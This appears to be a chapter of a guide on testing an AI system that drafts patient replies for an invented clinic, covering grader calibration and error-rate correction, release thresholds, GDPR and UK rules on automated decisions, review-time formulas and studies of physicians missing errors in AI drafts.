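Running a case several times shows how consistent the system is on that case. It does little to show how the system would handle other cases. If *n* cases each run *k* times, the variance of the average error rate is roughly

*V*(between cases)/*n* + *V*(within cases)/(*nk*)

More runs shrink only the second term. Even with unlimited runs, the first term remains, and only new cases can reduce it.

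The clinic runs its 70 dangerous cases five times each, producing 350 drafts. Suppose the correlation between two runs of the same case is 0.8, because most cases either nearly always pass or nearly always fail. The usual correction divides the number of drafts by 1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.8, where *k* is the number of runs per case. With five runs the divisor is 4.2, so the 350 drafts carry about as much information as 83 separate cases. Ignoring this correlation can make intervals far too narrow. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tested how language models reason in games, and its intervals became a median of 4.1 times wider after allowing for trials that shared a prompt and a game.

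Repeating each question can still reveal a difference that an average hides. In an example from NIST, a group of models scored about 83% both on questions about simple tables and on questions about logical arguments. The models tended to get a given table question consistently right or consistently wrong, but their answers to the same logic question varied more. A team can investigate a question that a model always gets wrong, but if the model gets it wrong one time in five, the answer may be right whenever someone checks.

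### Setting up a model grader

Two clinicians can score 300 drafts, but they would need a model grader to score 30,000. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes automatic grading, often by a language model, as increasingly central to how organisations compare AI systems.

To set up the grader, the clinic gives it the patient's message, the record and leaflet that the system used, the draft and the scoring guide. The prompt asks for a verdict on each rule in a fixed format, with the passage that supports it. The clinic fixes the grader's snapshot and settings, because a change to the grader could look like a change in the drafts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites research finding that graders tend to favour longer and more confident answers, as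 well as their own outputs. To reduce the bias towards their own outputs, the clinic may also choose a grader from a different model family.

Next, clinicians score a calibration set without seeing the grader's verdicts. This set must be separate from the examples the clinic used to write the grader's prompt. The clinic then calculates the grader's detection rate, the share of bad drafts it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of good drafts it flags. Overall agreement can mislead, as it can with two human scorers, because serious errors are rare.

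The detection rate is hard to measure when errors are rare. A random calibration set of 300 drafts would contain about six bad ones, so the clinic needs to add more bad drafts, perhaps ones generated with earlier versions of the prompt. Their errors should resemble those the current system makes, or the measured detection rate will not apply to it.

### Correcting the grader's count

The share of drafts that a grader flags is a biased estimate of the error rate, because some flagged drafts are good and some bad drafts escape. If *r* is the true error rate, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false-alarm rate, the expected share of flagged drafts is

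*f* = *dr* + *a*(1 − *r*)

and solving for *r* gives

*r* = (*f* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*)

Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect screening tests since 1978. Suppose the clinic's grader flags 90% of bad drafts and 5% of good ones. Suppose also that it flags 8% of the 1,200 clinical drafts from the silent trial. The estimated true rate of bad drafts is then (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5%. Out of every 1,000 drafts, about 35 would be bad, and the grader would flag about 32 of them, along with 48 good ones.

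The corrected rate needs its own interval, which must allow for uncertainty in *d* and *a* as well as in *f*. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give one based on the following variance, with small adjustments for small samples:

[ *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *r*²*d*(1 − *d*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *r*)²*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₀ ] / (*d* − *a*)²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of bad and good drafts in the calibration set. With 40 bad and 260 good drafts, the clinic's interval runs from 0% to about 7%. That is wider than the 0.9% to 4.3% the clinicians got by scoring 300 random drafts themselves. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. If it were 7% instead of 5%, the corrected error rate would drop from 3.5% to 1.2%. More expert scores for good drafts would narrow the interval, while grading thousands more drafts would barely change it.

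Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the experts' own result and uses the grader to adjust it:

estimate = expert rate + *λ* × (flag rate on unscored drafts − flag rate on expert-scored drafts)

The weight *λ* shrinks towards zero when the grader is uninformative. If the grader flagged 7% of the 300 drafts that the clinicians scored and 8.3% of the other 900, a *λ* of about 0.25 would move the estimate from 2.0% to 2.3%. A grader that seems accurate can add little when errors are rare. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a grader is worth using when its squared correlation with human scores is at least 0.4, and is too poor to use below 0.2. The example grader's squared correlation is about 0.23 if the true error rate is 2%, and about 0.33 if it is 3.5%.

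Arawjo also warns against skipping the correction because the grader agrees closely with experts. In his simulations, statistical tests on raw grader scores produced false findings, and for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". His software requires at least 15 human labels to report statistics, but 15 is far too few to measure a rare error.

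The screening-test correction becomes unstable as *d* − *a* approaches zero. If a grader flags 30% of bad drafts and 25% of good ones, each extra percentage point of flagged drafts adds 20 points to the estimated error rate. The formula gives a negative estimate when the share of drafts flagged is lower than the grader's false-alarm rate.

Reusing one grader calibration for several models can also distort comparisons between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one grader's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with a shared calibration widened the gap to 33.0 points, with an interval that firmly excluded zero. The grader's *d* − *a* was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, against 0.38 on Qwen's. Fiedler recommends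 reporting these figures with intervals for each model, and making weaker claims when the figures are poor. A deployer that changes its model therefore has to recalibrate the grader.

### Graders that miss what is left out

A grader can also be good at finding one kind of error and almost useless at finding another. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether graders notice omissions in clinical notes drafted by AI scribes, which write up a consultation from its recording. Earlier human audits had found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes.

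The researchers first needed notes that were certainly missing a known fact. All 98 of the clinicians' reference notes that they checked in public datasets differed materially from their transcripts, so the researchers listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the reference note to match, and made a copy with one planted error. This produced 500 pairs of notes, 298 with an omission and 202 with added or altered content. The main evaluation used 293 omissions, all 202 other errors and 112 clean notes.

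They then built eight graders by combining three choices: whether to check accuracy alone or completeness too, whether to answer yes/no or with a score from 0 to 10, and whether to ask once or eight times. In the table, the two middle columns show how often each grader scored the flawed note below its clean copy, counting ties as half, so 0.50 is no better than chance. The last two columns show how often each grader flagged a note when judging it on its own, as it would have to in real use.

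| Grader | Added or altered content | Omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, yes/no, once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy, yes/no, eight times | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes/no, eight times | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Accuracy, score, once | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
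| Accuracy, score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, once | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Fox and colleagues called detection usable if the detection rate exceeded the grader's false-alarm rate by more than chance would explain and the false-alarm rate was no more than 10%. None of the eight graders met this standard. For omissions, the last grader in the table has a detection rate only 0.018 above its false-alarm rate (*d* − *a*), so a one-percentage-point change in the share of flagged notes would change the corrected omission rate by about 56 percentage points.

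Five types of remedy, including the three in the table, failed to restore usable detection. Asking about completeness made the graders flag more notes of every kind, including clean ones. Asking for a score instead of a yes/no answer made them flag fewer notes of every kind. Asking eight times had the smallest effect on the paired comparison.

The fourth remedy was to reword the prompt. The researchers took a grader that their company already used and added an explicit instruction to report omissions. Detection rose from 13.1% to 25.6%, but the false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1%, above the limit. The fifth remedy was an automatic optimiser that rewrote prompts and kept the versions that scored better. On notes the optimiser had never seen, its version of the best grader caught 11 of 131 omissions, down from 17, with the same false-alarm rate. Its version of a grader that checked facts one by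 one caught 22, up from 21.

The researchers' explanation is that an omission leaves no text for the grader to point to. Replacing the question "is anything missing?" with a list of specific checks helped. A multi-step process that listed the transcript's facts, graded their importance and looked for each one in the note caught 24.6% of notes with omissions, with a 2.7% false alarm rate, for about $0.45 a note. A single prompt with the same procedure and more room to reason caught 36.9%, with a 6.2% false alarm rate, for about $0.05 a note. In the 57 cases where the note stated the missing fact under another heading, the multi-step process caught none and the single prompt caught 4.

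The main results come from one family of models, which the researchers ran without extended reasoning. A grader from a second family caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms, so the failure to catch omissions in single notes is not universal, although that grader was also much better at spotting added or altered content. The researchers planted the errors, and no independent clinician has confirmed that the omissions would count as documentation failures. On 261 real notes, false alarms for the two improved methods rose to 22.4% and 44.2% at their original settings. The researchers sell evaluation tools, though they released their prompts and most of their data.

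For the invented clinic, the worst error is a draft that fails to tell the patient to seek emergency care. The clinic should use its grader to check whether that advice is present, and should measure separately how well the grader detects missing advice and wrong advice. Clinicians should still score the dangerous cases themselves.

### Turning the estimates into a decision

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats release as a statistical test. The deployer sets a failure-rate threshold, assumes the true rate is at or above it, and releases the system only if the results make that assumption implausible. The deployer can still err by releasing a system that is too unreliable or by holding back one that is good enough.

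Suppose the clinic requires the upper end of its interval for serious errors in clinical drafts to be below 5%. With 300 cases, it can accept at most 7 errors. A system with a true error rate of exactly 5% would pass only about 1.6% of the time, but a system with a true rate of 2% would fail by chance about one time in four. Testing more cases would reduce the risk of rejecting the better system, so the clinic should do this calculation before choosing the size of the test.

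Feng and colleagues also show how to run the test with a grader. A 5% tolerance corresponds to 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.05, or 9.25% of drafts flagged. To allow for uncertainty in the clinic's calibration, the flagged share must be below about 6.7%. The grader flagged 8%, so the system fails this version of the test, even though it passes on the clinicians' own 300 scores. The two results are compatible because the grader's evidence is weaker. The clinic must say in advance which result it will use, or it will be tempted to pick the one it prefers.

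Serious errors and average quality need separate limits. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes an older experiment in which further training raised a model's conversation scores from a model grader but barely changed its score on a knowledge test. A clinic that combined both into one number could let pleasant wording make up for dangerous advice. Its invented limits might be:

| Measure | Limit fixed before the test | Result |
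|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in random clinical drafts | Upper end of interval below 5% | 4.3%, met |
| Dangerous cases with a serious error in any run | At most 1 of 70 | 7 of 70, missed |
| Average quality, rated from 1 to 5 | No more than 0.2 below staff replies | 0.3 above, met |

The clinic should also compare the drafts with the replies staff write now. Suppose clinicians find serious errors in 9 of 300 staff replies, or 3.0%, against 2.0% for the drafts. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 points better to 2 points worse, so the drafts could still be worse than the staff replies. The silent trial produced a draft and a staff reply for each message, so the clinic can estimate the difference more precisely by comparing them message by message. If staff make more serious errors than the limit allows, rejecting the system only because it exceeds that limit could leave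 patients worse off.

With these results, the clinic has four options. It could release the system for all messages, but that would mean ignoring its own limit. It could release it more narrowly, but restricting it to administrative messages would not be safe, because some of the dangerous cases are symptoms mentioned at the end of a prescription request. Requests sent through an appointment form without a free-text box would be safer, but the clinic would have to test those separately.

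More testing makes sense when the interval for an error rate includes the limit, or after the clinic has fixed a fault. The clinic should set the new sample size in advance, because someone who keeps adding cases and stops as soon as the system passes will eventually approve a bad system. If the system still fails the dangerous cases after several attempted fixes, the clinic should not use it for clinical messages.

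### Who signs, and whether the limits are arbitrary

The person who signs off on the release should be accountable for the harm that a bad draft could cause and have the power to refuse. For clinical drafts, that is probably the clinic's medical director. Whoever wrote the prompt should present the evidence but not approve the release, for the same reason that bank supervisors want independent experts to challenge a model. A small clinic with no independent expert could ask a neighbouring one to review the results. The approval should cover a specific version of the system and set of uses, with the limits and results attached.

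A clinic without a written limit on the error rate still has to decide whether to release the model, and it will do so after seeing the result, when the money is spent and people want to launch. Setting a limit before testing avoids this, even though any number is arbitrary, as critics often point out. Statistics cannot show how much harm is acceptable, and an error rate of 4.9% is practically the same as one of 5.1%.

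The clinic can also give reasons for choosing 5%. That limit allows up to 30 serious errors in 600 clinical drafts a week, before review. The medical director can ask how many of these errors reviewers would catch, how the rest would affect patients, and how many errors staff make today. If the answers suggest that 30 is too many, the limit should be lower and the test larger. It also helps to check whether the decision would change at 4% or 6%. At 4%, the clinic's pass would have been a fail, and the medical director should know this before signing.

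## Choosing which outputs a person must review

Even if the hypothetical clinic's drafts meet the 5% limit, people still need to catch the remaining errors before patients read the replies. Reading all 2,000 weekly drafts closely would use up much of the time the system saves, so the clinic has to decide which drafts need a reviewer and how long to spend on each.

### Sorting uses by what an error could do

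Five questions help to rank the stakes. Here the clinic applies them to two kinds of draft:

| Question | Confirming an appointment | Advice about a rash after a new tablet |
|---|---|---|
| How severe is the harm? | A wasted journey | Possibly an untreated allergic reaction |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, by rebooking | Not always, if treatment comes late |
| How many people does it affect? | Usually one | Usually one |
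| Can the patient notice and contest it? | Yes, at the reception desk | Probably not until she gets worse |
| Does the output inform a decision or make it? | The booking system still holds the real time | The patient may act on the reply alone |

A single bad answer can be enough to require review, so the clinic should not average the answers. The advice about the rash reaches only one patient, but that does not make it safer for her. The number of people affected can also help the clinic decide where to check. If a leaflet gives the wrong opening hours, hundreds of drafts may repeat the mistake, and correcting the leaflet is quicker than reading every draft.

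In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says a decision may be significant if it affects someone's finances, job, health, education, housing, access to essential services, reputation, behaviour or choices. Other deployers can use this list as a starting point. The same decision can matter much more to some people, such as children, than to others. A deployer that cannot reliably tell these groups apart should protect everyone.

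### Review before effect, on appeal or by sample

Reviewing outputs before they take effect is the only kind of review that can stop an error from reaching the person it would harm. It also takes the most work, because someone has to read every draft.

Reviewing outputs only when someone appeals costs less, but it depends on people noticing the error while it can still be corrected. Jake Moffatt could challenge the Air Canada chatbot's answer because he learned it was wrong when the airline refused him a refund, and money could make up for his loss. But a patient who is wrongly told that her rash is harmless has no reason to complain.

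Review by sample means checking some outputs at random to estimate the error rate and find repeated faults. If the clinic checked 5% of its 1,400 weekly administrative drafts, it would read 70 a week, and about 95% of the errors would go out unread. That may be acceptable for errors that are easy to correct. The clinic could review clinical drafts before they take effect, sample the administrative ones and give every patient an easy way to reach staff.

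### What European and UK law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), an organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Decisions that use health data need explicit consent or grounds of substantial public interest.

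Under 2017 guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" each time, because human involvement must be meaningful rather than a token review. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A deployer therefore cannot avoid the rule just by describing an output as advice to a human decision-maker.

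The Dutch data protection authority applied Article 22 to Uber in August 2026 and fined the company €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that received the drivers' complaint, attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority's deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first, as quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

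Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. In a report carried by Euronext, the company said it had never automated permanent deactivations. The events took place from 2018 to 2022, before most companies used language models, but Article 22 covers any kind of software. The European Commission proposed weakening the article as part of a wider reform of digital law. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital-rights network EDRi, reports that member states dropped that change in an early compromise draft.

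The UK now allows most significant automated decisions, provided that the organisation offers safeguards, but keeps tighter conditions for health and other sensitive data. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". In the ICO's draft guidance, involvement is meaningful if the reviewer:

- assesses the decision at a point where this can still affect the outcome
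- is able to influence the outcome
- has the discretion and authority to change it
- has the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- takes the relevant data into account

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person, and the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as review. The guidance is not final. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's AI and ADM guidance as forthcoming.

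Most employers using automated recruitment tools told the ICO that managers made the decisions, but its *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers facing many applications were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a tool labels candidates red, amber or green. A manager studies the green candidates but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person confirmed them. One hiring process can therefore include meaningful review for successful candidates and none for rejected ones.

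Most of the invented clinic's replies give information and probably do not count as significant decisions. A system that used patients' records to refuse them appointments would be making significant decisions, and the clinic could not provide the required human involvement by reviewing only a sample of them.

The AI Act's additional duties for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

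The European Commission's *Article 26* page requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. If deployers have reason to think a system presents a serious enough risk, they must suspend it.

Neither article requires a person to approve every output of every high-risk system. The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. For other uses, the deployer must decide what is proportionate. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody explains exactly how.

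### How much checking pays

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a way to calculate how long a reviewer should spend on a draft. It adapts a theory of search that a US Navy research group published in 1946. The calculation needs four numbers:

- *q* is the probability that a draft is wrong.
- κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. (It has nothing to do with Cohen's kappa.)
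- *R* is the number of minutes needed to repair an error that the reviewer finds.
- *c* is the cost in minutes of an error that escapes.

If a draft contains an error, a reviewer who checks it for *V* minutes finds the error with probability 1 − e^(−*V*/κ). With κ = 5, five minutes of checking finds about 63% of errors and ten minutes about 86%, so each extra minute finds fewer. The expected cost of a draft, in minutes, is

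*V* + *q* [ (1 − e^(−*V*/κ)) *R* + e^(−*V*/κ) *c* ]

The first minute of checking is worth roughly *q*(*c* − *R*)/κ minutes. That is the chance of an error, times the saving from catching it, divided by the time it takes to find one. Checking pays if this is more than 1, or in other words if

*q* > κ/(*c* − *R*)

As the reviewer continues, the value of another minute shrinks in proportion to e^(−*V*/κ). The reviewer should stop when it has fallen to 1, which gives the best checking time:

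*V* = κ ln( *q*(*c* − *R*)/κ )

The clinic can apply this to both kinds of draft. The clinical values of κ, *R* and *c* come from Lijo's example. The 3% error rate is a cautious choice within the clinic's interval of 0.9% to 4.3%. The administrative values are invented.

| | Clinical drafts | Administrative drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a week | 600 | 1,400 |
| Error rate, *q* | 3% | 2% |
| Time to find an error, κ | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
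| Time to repair it, *R* | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Cost if it escapes, *c* | 600 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Error rate above which checking pays | 5/590, or 0.85% | 2/25, or 8% |
| Best checking time per draft | 6.3 minutes | None |
| Checking time per week | 63 hours | None |

For administrative drafts, reviewing a sample is enough. Reviewing every draft for two minutes would take about 47 hours a week and save only about 7 hours of later work. Even the upper end of the clinic's interval for the rate of serious administrative errors, 7.1%, is below the 8% threshold. But the estimate of 30 minutes per error is based on mistakes like a wrong appointment time. A prescription request that mentions chest pain in its last line belongs with the clinical messages, whatever subject the patient chose.

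The best checking time for the clinic depends heavily on the error rate. It falls to 4.3 minutes a draft, or 43 hours a week, if the error rate is 2%, and rises to 8.1 minutes, or 81 hours, if the rate is 4.3%. The clinic should therefore budget for a range of hours.

The formula also implies that making errors easier to find does more for patients than making them rarer. At a 3% error rate, the clinic would expect 18 wrong clinical drafts a week, of which reviewers would find about 13 and miss 5. If a better language model halved the error rate to 1.5%, the best checking time would drop to 29 hours a week, but reviewers would still miss about 5 errors because they would spend less time on each draft. If the error rate stayed at 3% but the software displayed the relevant leaflet passage beside each claim, and this halved κ to 2.5 minutes, checking would take 49 hours a week and reviewers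 would miss only 2 or 3 errors.

### Where the formula stops being a guide

Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs introduce no new errors and that reviewers never flag a good draft by mistake. Lijo also assumes that the reviewer knows the true error rate and decides in advance how long to check. The exact formula fails if the chance of finding an error follows a different curve, but the prediction that people who trust a system too much will check less and miss more errors holds for any curve.

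Trusting a system too much usually leads to greater losses than trusting it too little. Suppose the clinic's reviewers believed that the error rate was 0.3% when it was really 3%. They would stop checking, because 0.3% is below the threshold. The clinic would save about 65 hours of checking and repairs a week, but 18 errors would reach patients instead of 5, and the clinic would spend about 129 more hours dealing with them later. Lijo calculates that the loss from overestimating a system's reliability tenfold can be nearly five times the loss from underestimating it tenfold.

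Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures, and could look up the correct values one at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures would be worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked either every figure or none in 96% of reviews, whereas the formula predicts a gradual increase in effort.

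In another test, 30% of the briefs contained an error, but the reviewer was told that only 3% did. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief than when it knew the true rate, and it missed errors in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Telling it to treat the 3% figure as unverified barely helped. In many reviews, it called the figure unverified and then checked nothing.

The experiment was small, with one reviewer model and planted errors, and Lijo draws no direct conclusions from it about people. The prediction that a better drafting model does not change the number of errors that escape review remains untested, because no errors escaped in the relevant trials.

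A more basic problem is that ten hours per error may cover the staff time needed to sort out a bad reply, but it leaves out what happens to the patient. Raising *c* to 1,000 hours would increase the best checking time to 29 minutes a draft, but the result would depend mostly on a made-up number. For the gravest cases, the clinic should instead have a rule that a clinician reads every draft about a possible emergency or a change of medicine, even if the formula gives a checking time of zero. The formula can help the clinic plan staff time for the other drafts, where errors can be repaired and staff hours are a fair measure of their effects.

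### Sending only some drafts to a reviewer

Many deployers would like to review only the drafts most likely to be wrong, so they need a signal that separates good drafts from bad ones. The signal could be the language model's own confidence, measured by the probabilities of the tokens it chose, a confidence score that it writes, or how much several drafts of the same reply disagree. Deployers could instead train a separate classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on drafts that clinicians have already scored.

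The clinic should test any such signal on scored drafts that nobody used to build it. Suppose clinicians score 600 clinical drafts and find 18 bad ones. The clinic ranks all 600 by the signal and looks at the riskiest 240:

| Group in the invented test | Drafts | Bad drafts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 40% | 240 | 14 | 5.8% |
| Remaining 60% | 360 | 4 | 1.1% |

The signal picks out bad drafts better than chance, since 240 drafts chosen at random would include only about 7 bad ones. But the error rate among the remaining drafts is still above the 0.85% threshold, so the clinic should not skip reviewing them. The share of errors that the signal catches is also uncertain, because the estimate rests on only 18 errors (the 95% interval is about 55% to 91%).

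The signal can help the clinic divide its reviewers' time instead. Under Lijo's formula, reviewers should spend about 9.6 minutes on each risky draft and 1.4 minutes on each of the others. That would take 47 hours a week rather than 63 and let through about the same number of errors. But reviewers could easily end up only glancing at the drafts that get 1.4 minutes, as the hiring managers did with red candidates.

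Confidence signals are particularly weak at detecting omissions. If a draft leaves out the advice to seek emergency care, every remaining sentence may be correct and score as highly probable. The clinic should run its 70 dangerous cases through the router and count how many would reach a reviewer, because a router can have a high average detection rate and still miss the emergencies.

Sorting messages into clinical and administrative also determines which ones get clinical review. If a classifier sent 2% of the 600 clinical messages to the administrative side, 12 a week would bypass that review. The clinic should measure this error rate separately and set the classifier to treat doubtful messages as clinical.

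### When drafts outnumber reviewers

A review policy works only if the clinic has enough reviewers. Suppose its staff can spend 45 hours a week checking clinical drafts instead of the 63 the formula recommends. If they spread the time evenly, each draft gets 4.5 minutes, and the expected number of escaped errors rises from about 5 a week to 7, although the records would still show that a person had approved every draft.

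If reviewers keep to 6.3 minutes, a backlog builds up. Queues can become long even when there is just enough staff time, because messages arrive unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer who is busy for a share *u* of the time, the average wait is

average time per draft × *u*/(1 − *u*)

If the reviewer spends 6.5 minutes on each draft, including repairs, a draft waits about 26 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and about two hours at 95%. The clinic needs to order the queue by urgency so that an emergency message does not wait behind a question about hay fever.

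The clinic should also decide in advance what it will do when the queue passes a set length. It could move staff from other work, tell patients to expect a delay or stop generating the lowest-priority drafts. The software should never send a clinical draft just because nobody has read it in time.

### Evidence that would justify less review

A low rate of edits is weak evidence that the drafts are accurate, since reviewers may be missing errors. The clinic should instead take a random sample of the system's drafts, before reviewers edit them, and score them as carefully as it scored the original test.

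The rule of three gives the approximate sample size. To show with 95% confidence that the clinical error rate is below 0.85%, the clinic would need 352 drafts with no serious errors. If it found one error, it would need about 560 drafts in total. A system with a true error rate of 3% would almost never pass this test. The administrative threshold of 8% needs only 36 clean drafts, and the clinic already has 50.

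The clinic might also search its records for kinds of message that seem safe enough to exempt from review, but some would seem safe only by luck. In one of Lijo's simulations, every task had a true success rate of 80%, and a task counted as reliable if at least nine of its ten audited drafts passed. About 38% of the tasks qualified, and 93% of their audited drafts had passed. The clinic should therefore choose candidates for exemption using one set of drafts and test them on another.

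Even with good results, the clinic should reduce review in stages and keep full review for the cases it has reserved for a clinician. It might first stop reviewing a random half of the drafts about one minor topic and keep auditing a sample of both halves. It should write down beforehand what would make it resume full review, such as one serious error in the unreviewed half. It should also restart its count of clean drafts when it changes the model or prompt, because the earlier drafts came from a different system.

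## Making human review catch errors

The invented clinic's review plan assumes that a reviewer who spends 6.3 minutes on a clinical draft will find about 72% of the errors, so that 5 of the 18 bad drafts each week reach patients. The 72% comes from a formula and an example, not from observing reviewers. Experiments with doctors suggest that the real figure can be much lower.

### What doctors missed in AI-drafted messages

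The closest evidence to the clinic's situation is a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and could edit them before "sending". Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors planted in four of the drafts. One draft misspelt a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

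In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. The average physician missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and one physician corrected all four. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only five noticed the ketoacidosis. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited each faulty draft and left the error in, so an edit does not prove that the reviewer caught the error.

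In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians still said the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% said they were safe to use. The researchers suspect that the many good drafts made the physicians less watchful.

The study was small, with four errors and one group of doctors. All the doctors worked from AI drafts, so the study cannot show how many mistakes they would have made writing their own replies. They may also have taken less care than usual because no patient was at risk. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, compared with 3% at the clinic. If reliable drafts make people complacent, real reviewers could do worse.

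An earlier study of GPT-4 drafts, reported by Medical Xpress (2024), found that replies physicians had edited were closer in length and content to the AI drafts than to replies physicians wrote themselves. It also found that 7.1% of the drafts could have put a patient at risk if sent unedited.

If the clinic's reviewers also caught one error in three, they would stop 6 of the 18 bad clinical drafts each week and let 12 through. At 6.3 minutes a draft, the formula would then give an average of about 16 minutes to find an error, not 5.

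Reviewers do better in some other settings. Fox and colleagues, who studied omissions in clinical notes, collected published figures for human readers. In one study, clinicians who had the source document beside the note caught 50.4% of omissions, which Fox and colleagues consider optimistic. In another, twelve radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of missing words, averaging 61.8%, but a missing word is easier to spot than a missing piece of advice. The physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as factual errors, unlike model graders, which are much worse at noticing omissions.

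### How wrong advice affects professionals

Doctors can miss an error because they are busy or because they don't know the answer. Researchers separate automation bias from these causes by giving some professionals good advice and others bad advice on the same cases.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. They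 chose the right main diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

These averages include three cases with sound advice, so the effect on the flawed cases was probably larger. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. However, both groups could consult it, so some of the 14 points may reflect the loss of useful help rather than harm from misleading help.

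Experience partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions came from the researchers, not from a language model.

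Newer results for experienced doctors are more encouraging. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool to assess skin conditions. Explanations from a language model improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

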